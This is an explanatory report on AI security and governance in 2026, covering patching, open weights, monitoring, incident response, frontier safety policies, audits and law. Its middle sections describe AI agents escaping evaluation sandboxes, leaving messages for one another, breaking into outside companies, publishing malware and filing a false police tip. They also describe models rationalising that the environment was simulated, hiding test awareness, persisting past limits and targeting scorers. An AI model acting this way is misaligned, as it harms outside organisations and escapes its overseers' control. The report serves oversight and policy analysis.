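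The value of the head start depends on how quickly people install the fix. When a software maker issues an update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target the many people who haven't installed the update. RAND describes ransomware that, between 2015 and 2018, still used flaws from 2010–2012, and a break-in at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw fixed more than two years earlier. A few months of restricted access may therefore protect a browser that updates itself overnight but do little for a hospital with old equipment. Anthropic's policy proposals include giving operators of critical infrastructure technical support and replacing their oldest software.

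Restricted access also depends on weight security. If Anthropic is at or just below level 3, a capable state might steal the model instead of applying for access. Another developer could also release a model with similar abilities to everybody. Restriction delays access in both cases, though outsiders can't tell for how long.

### Models that anyone can download

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers who publish a model's weights lose control of it. They can't disable copies on other people's computers the way they can close accounts on their own service, and they can't make the owners of those copies install a safer version. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

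Developers permanently lose control of a model once its weights are public, and this has also happened by accident. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024.

There is still a good case for open release. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business doesn't have to worry that its supplier will change the model or raise the price. Openness also spreads power over an important technology beyond a few companies. That was presumably part of the appeal of the open letter on the importance of open-weight models, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* in August.

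Safety researchers also benefit, because outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of a model they can use only through a company's website. Anthropic's researchers built a tool for reading that activity, described below, and released trained versions for popular open models so that people elsewhere could test the method and look for faults.

Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends on what the model adds to what people can already do. The argument for openness is easy to accept for a model that writes decent marketing copy and mediocre code, but much weaker for the first model able to guide a beginner through making a virus, because releasing it by mistake can't be undone. A developer can first offer the model through its own service, then decide whether to publish the weights after seeing how people use it. It can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. That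 protection remains after someone downloads the weights, though they can still try to teach the missing material back to the model.

### Limiting what a model can reach

An agent can do only as much damage as its access allows, so the old security rule of least privilege applies. Under this rule, each user or program gets only the access it needs for the job. A coding agent might work on a copy of a project inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no passwords to the live service and no internet connection. It then proposes a change, which a person reviews before it reaches customers.

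But many useful tasks need more access than this. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install a missing library, so engineers open connections, which they might misconfigure. Several test environments failed in 2026 partly because of such mistakes.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the company's internal precautions into those that block an action and those that check it afterwards. Blocking precautions include sandboxes, weight security, reviews of code changes and some classifiers. Blocking slows work down and sometimes stops harmless actions, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as sending the weights to an outside computer. If an agent edits a file badly, a check the next morning may be enough, because someone can restore the previous day's version.

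### Watching a model in use

Monitoring starts with records, which for a chatbot usually include the request, the answer, the account and any safeguard that was triggered. For an agent, it is also useful to record each command it ran, file it opened and website it contacted. RAND's security levels add a separate log of everyone who accesses the weights, and from level 4 that log needs hardware protection so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

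Software checks most of this material. It can score a single exchange for signs of misuse, as the classifiers do, and look for patterns across an account, such as daily questions over two weeks that each look harmless but cover one step of a process. Other programs look for unusual behaviour inside the company, such as an employee's login suddenly copying large files at night. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or go to a person for review.

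People can review very few of the conversations users have with a model. If a service handles a million requests a day and its software flags one in a thousand, reviewers get 1,000 cases a day. If each reviewer handles 100, that takes ten people. Flagging one in a hundred would catch more misuse but would take a hundred people, most of them reading innocent conversations. Developers therefore tend to run a second automatic check on flagged cases and send reviewers those where the decision is serious or unclear, such as whether to ban an account or warn the police. Review also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and a company that keeps those conversations for safety has to protect them from its own staff.

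Monitoring an agent is also difficult because the same action can be a mistake or part of a plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. But the institute found in a separate report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

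One response is to translate the model's activations, the internal numbers that probes also use, into words a person can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second uses only that description to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

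Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this tool to examine it and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for a safety test because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

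Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now they are best used as an additional warning, particularly when the model's written reasoning looks innocent but its actions look suspicious.

### Responding to an incident

Once a monitor finds something serious, staff have to stop the harm before they fully understand it. They can suspend an account, cancel an agent's passwords or switch users back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. They also need to save the records straight away, because an investigation may depend on logged commands that the system would normally delete after a few days.

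Investigators then try to find the extent and cause of the problem. If one person used a new jailbreak, they search for other accounts that used it. If an agent did something nobody asked for, they try to learn whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed an attacker's instruction or ignored a restriction it had understood. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends considerable effort on investigations like these. The company then tells the people affected, fixes the fault and adds the case to its tests so that a later model doesn't repeat it.

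AI companies can't count on being the first to notice when their models cause harm. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Developers therefore need to give outsiders a way to reach, at any hour, someone with the authority to stop a running system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that goes further by placing independent evaluators inside the company, where they would have access similar to that of its own risk staff and would report incidents themselves.

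A company has far fewer options once its model's weights are stolen. It can find and close the route the thief used, warn the government, and tell likely targets what the model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can also use its own copy to look for them and help get them fixed before the thief finds them.

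## Why did test environments fail in 2026?

Before releasing a model, developers test how good it is at hacking by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. For these tests, developers usually switch off classifiers and other safeguards to see what the model could do without them, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else. In 2026, models from at least four companies got into real organisations' systems during tests.

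### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They sometimes needed extra software, which OpenAI let them download from an internal server that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents used that server to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

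Staff had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 an alert led responders to the test and the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The leaders handling the response didn't know how important the messages were. Responders rebuilt the server, removed a login that many agents had shared and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day agents were online again through a different flaw.

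Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

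On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a day after an alert about activity on its own research computers. It stopped the test, shut down the research model and rebuilt the affected systems. It also removed the software server from that research environment and began adding a second, independent layer of network isolation around risky work.

### Anthropic's open sandboxes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

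In all four cases, an outside partner, Irregular, built the sandbox, which was meant to have no internet connection. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the connection was open, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping the sandbox.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took passwords and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records.
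- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

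Anthropic halted its hacking tests on July 23 and notified the three organisations it then knew about on July 27. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

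Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

### The false police tip

Some tests are meant to run on the live internet, where the barrier is mostly instructions. On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

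Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The harm was small, since the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

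The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also run commands on an outside server through a software flaw, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies and, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

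### Detection delay

Harm is a poor measure of how well a company contains its models, because it depends heavily on luck. If the false tip had named an innocent person and reached a detective, Anthropic would probably have taken just as long to find it. The time between an action and its discovery is a better measure of the company's engineering.

| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Delay |
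|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Claude sends the false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July disclosures | April | July 24 | About 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of the tip's discovery. Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police.

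Nine days was far too long, even though the others took longer. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Anthropic's models worked more slowly, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that took an hour to raise the alarm would still have had time to stop them. But Anthropic generally had software review only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

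OpenAI's nine-day figure also leaves out the earlier warnings. Its staff had seen agents on the internet more than six weeks before the attack, so the failure there was largely a failure to escalate. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several signs that the models were breaking out.

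OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with knowledge of this incident. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

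Delays can be calculated only for incidents that someone eventually finds. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other break-ins as serious as the four. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, though the company started looking only because a competitor had disclosed a breakout.

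### What ordinary security would have prevented

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that these were failures of containment, and that both companies' disclosures show that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Anthropic's four cases fit this view well. Anthropic says they wouldn't have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed as intended, and someone could have discovered the open connection by trying to load a web page before the test began.

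The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and could not patch a flaw that nobody knew about. But a good security design allows for unknown flaws by limiting what an attacker gains from each one. OpenAI had put hundreds of supposedly separate agents on one server, given many of them the same login and let that server reach the internet. It then restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. A stricter design or a longer pause would probably have prevented most of the damage, even if the agents had behaved the same way.

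Ordinary practice would also have helped with the police tip. A model that is only practising on web pages does not need to send anything, so engineers could have followed the rule of least privilege and blocked form submissions in the browsing tool instead of relying on a list of instructions.

Anthropic's sandboxed tests also relied on written prompts. These told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false, and didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to list the permitted targets. An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas a false description gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the simulation.

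Clearer wording would have helped with some models. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But METR found that many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was outside their task.

### What needed better alignment

In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that Claude could reasonably have mistaken the real systems for simulated ones because it had been told it was offline, but the company had changed its mind by September.

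The strongest evidence came from Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Researchers restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

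Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The September interpretation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the model's account of itself.

This kind of reasoning can also defeat other safeguards. Anthropic's new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case in testing because the model's argument led them to treat the environment as simulated, though its new blocking monitors did catch the behaviour.

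The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A better sandbox would not have helped, since the connection was intentional. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own four cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to hack anything. But a month after saying so, it reported milder workarounds on real websites. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping.

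The agents' persistence also contributed to the problems at OpenAI. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to find solutions online. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' results.

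The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little about agents that already have them. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding models for reporting that they are stuck would help more, and both companies are now working on this. METR's account of the motive is better supported because it drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But its investigators had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could study and publish, and their investigation did not cover training.

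The evidence about training comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the original model and several public ones behaved less badly. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

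Newer models behave better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is unclear how they would act on the real internet. The set-up also matters, since OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get.

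### What changed

The incidents led to lawsuits and official inquiries, but the companies made the first changes themselves. In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. The UK institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. These precautions are sensible but make the tests less realistic. Customers will use these models on the live web, and a sealed copy of a few websites can't reproduce everything the models will find there.

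METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access, initially for eight weeks, to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes requirements for secure evaluation infrastructure. Its contributors met in May, two months before the first of these break-ins became public. But the document is a research agenda, and no company has to follow it.

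## Who decides whether a model is safe enough?

In the United States and Europe, an AI company doesn't need government approval to release a new model. The company decides for itself, usually by following a frontier safety framework, its published policy on what dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when it finds them. The framework names a capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which a model needs stronger precautions. Staff test the model against the threshold and write up the risk, and then a few named people approve, delay or refuse the release. OpenAI and Google have frameworks too, but Anthropic's is the easiest to follow through these steps because the company publishes long risk reports alongside it.

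### Thresholds and tests

The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A model crosses its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon of a known kind. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred experts that such a project would otherwise need. The policy also covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and systems that automate research, especially AI research.

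Developers often test whether a model can help with weapons by running an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers plans a task with the model and another plans it without. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that worrying results in such trials are one reason for the company's strict biological safeguards.

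Automated research is harder to test for. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, models' effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A warning would come too late if Anthropic waited to measure a full year of that growth, so it also counts a doubling that it expects. It can't rely much on set tasks any more, because its models have reached the top of the scale on the best ones, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

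For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ a good deal. It recommends that the industry guard against new weapons with security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons. It says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

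### The August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers models that existed on July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its treatment of misalignment resembles the safety cases that other industries use. Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, that the faults it knows about would do little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such a fault did exist, the company's precautions would have to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that they would. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models being either unable or not disposed to do serious harm unnoticed.

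Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed some embarrassing lapses, including a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also mention a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left these lapses out.

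The report came out a month after the date it covers, so it could not have guided decisions about models already in use by then. Anthropic separately reviews each new model before its staff start using it. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but it is a weak check on Claude itself. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the analysis behind such assessments, people should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

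Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave the final decision on thresholds and deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors. Anthropic says its current policy has similar governance commitments. The chief executive and the officer can therefore overrule the safety team, and only the board can readily overrule those two. The trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so by August. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the policy, but a report doesn't by itself stop a release.

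### METR's reviews

In October 2026 METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which considered whether Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made small changes in response to the company's comments.

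METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long act of sabotage without getting caught is fairly safe even if its training went wrong and few people are watching it. Anthropic's policy accepts that an early argument for safety may rest mostly on what models can't do. But that argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so the case for safety has to rely more on other evidence. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

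METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more serious criticism than disagreement about the rating, because a "low" result is weak evidence of low risk if the assessment would probably have come out the same when the risk was high.

METR saw more evidence than the public did. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the published version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

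METR had much better access for its November work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason on both safety and commercial grounds, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

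METR's objections can have little effect, because Anthropic's policy doesn't require METR's agreement before the company trains or releases a model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

### The November delay

Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he announced that, to that end, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse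 improved.

The main purpose of the training delay was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use when the training run starts, so they recover most of the lost time.

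Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic may lose customers over a six-week delay even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also doesn't measure the delay's main purpose, which was to give engineers time to protect the weights properly before there is a more valuable model to steal. If they use the time for that, the delay will have been worthwhile even at two days; otherwise it will have achieved very little. Anthropic set the higher standard for itself, and nobody outside the company can hold back the January run if Anthropic falls short.

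Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, maintained throughout the automation of AI research, would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that this would delay full automation by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

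Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude will come before the danger point, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland also wants to go further than Amodei, by pausing AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

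### What the law requires

Amodei thinks governments should be able to block a company from releasing a dangerous model, and even from training it or using it internally. Most of the rules now coming into force are weaker, requiring companies to publish their plans and report serious incidents.

The Paypers, a trade news site, compares the California and New York laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Next Web covers the EU's new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments, and Reuters reports its dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

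| Rule | Main duties | Deadline | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | 15 days to report an incident | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation | January 1, 2027 |
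| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | First audits in 2028 | Civil penalties | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | Incident reports "without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord | Form an internal safety team, hire outside auditors | December 31, 2026 | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

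The EU has the strongest powers, because the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the market. It could fine a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover up to $600 million. New York's $1 million fine equals about half an hour of that company's sales, so the state laws work mainly through publicity and the threat of further legal action.

A short reporting deadline also doesn't require a company to find incidents quickly, because the time limit in California's law starts only when the company discovers one. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that time, even if the tip had been serious enough to require a report. Such a rule may even slightly reward a company for not looking very hard. A duty to keep records and monitor tests would address the time before discovery, which is the longer part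 of the delay.

### Can a company rewrite its own limits?

An AI developer that sets its own safety rules can also change them, as Anthropic has done. Its May 2025 policy restated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with Version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July. The thresholds for new weapons and for automated research changed between the February and August risk reports.

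Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would still be useful in 2026. But Anthropic dropped the commitments while conceding that the situation it feared, having to pause while others went ahead, had not yet arisen. Nine months later it delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors, which suggests it could have kept at least a modest commitment.

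California law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and, if it makes an important change, to publish the new version with its reasons. But the company still chooses what goes into the framework. Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. When a company does this, its stricter promises stay voluntary because a regulator can enforce only the legal document.

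### Do audits check more than paperwork?

An auditor could confirm that a company has a risk report, a safety team and a signed approval for each release without learning whether any of them works. Anthropic notes in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Without an agreed standard, it is easier for an auditor to check whether a company followed its own procedure than whether the procedure was any good.

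Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher case against Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators access inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges answers that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

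METR told Anthropic that one report didn't support its conclusion and called the evidence in another far from adequate, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is tame. Gyges is still right about authority, because a company may ignore METR's opinion, however frank. A law could fix that without replacing METR's expertise if it required companies to give evaluators access and let a regulator act on what they found. Amodei now proposes to make the access compulsory. Lifland supports this and thinks the government should also be able to block models. Lifland argues that the government's judgement calls would be disputed, but would still be better than leaving companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

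Good audits would also find many problems. An auditor who sent test requests through the weapons classifiers every month could have discovered the eleven-month gap in the first month. These checks don't require a theory of misalignment or access to trade secrets, and they would be a sensible place for Illinois to start.

### Do the rules burden smaller firms?

A large company can hire a compliance department, but a start-up with 15 employees may have to take engineers off its product to comply. Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting small firms. New York requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents. Anthropic proposes that federal rules apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research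 and development. The spending test would cover a company that builds a powerful model before it has many customers.

These limits address the objection fairly well, but a company below them could still publish the weights of a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding a test based on what a model can do, though a small company would then have to pay for the evaluations that show whether the rules apply to it.

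Companies that operate nationally also complain about following a different law in each state. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin criticised this, and Amodei later said it could have been handled better. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. That is the better position while the federal government has only a voluntary accord.

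### Lawsuits and inquiries

Courts can hold a company responsible for harm even where no AI law applies. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warnings OpenAI's staff had before the attack will matter a great deal to that claim. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

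Amodei agrees that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they work best when someone can show who was hurt and how. They are much less useful against a risk that has not yet caused harm, or one so large that no company could pay for the damage.

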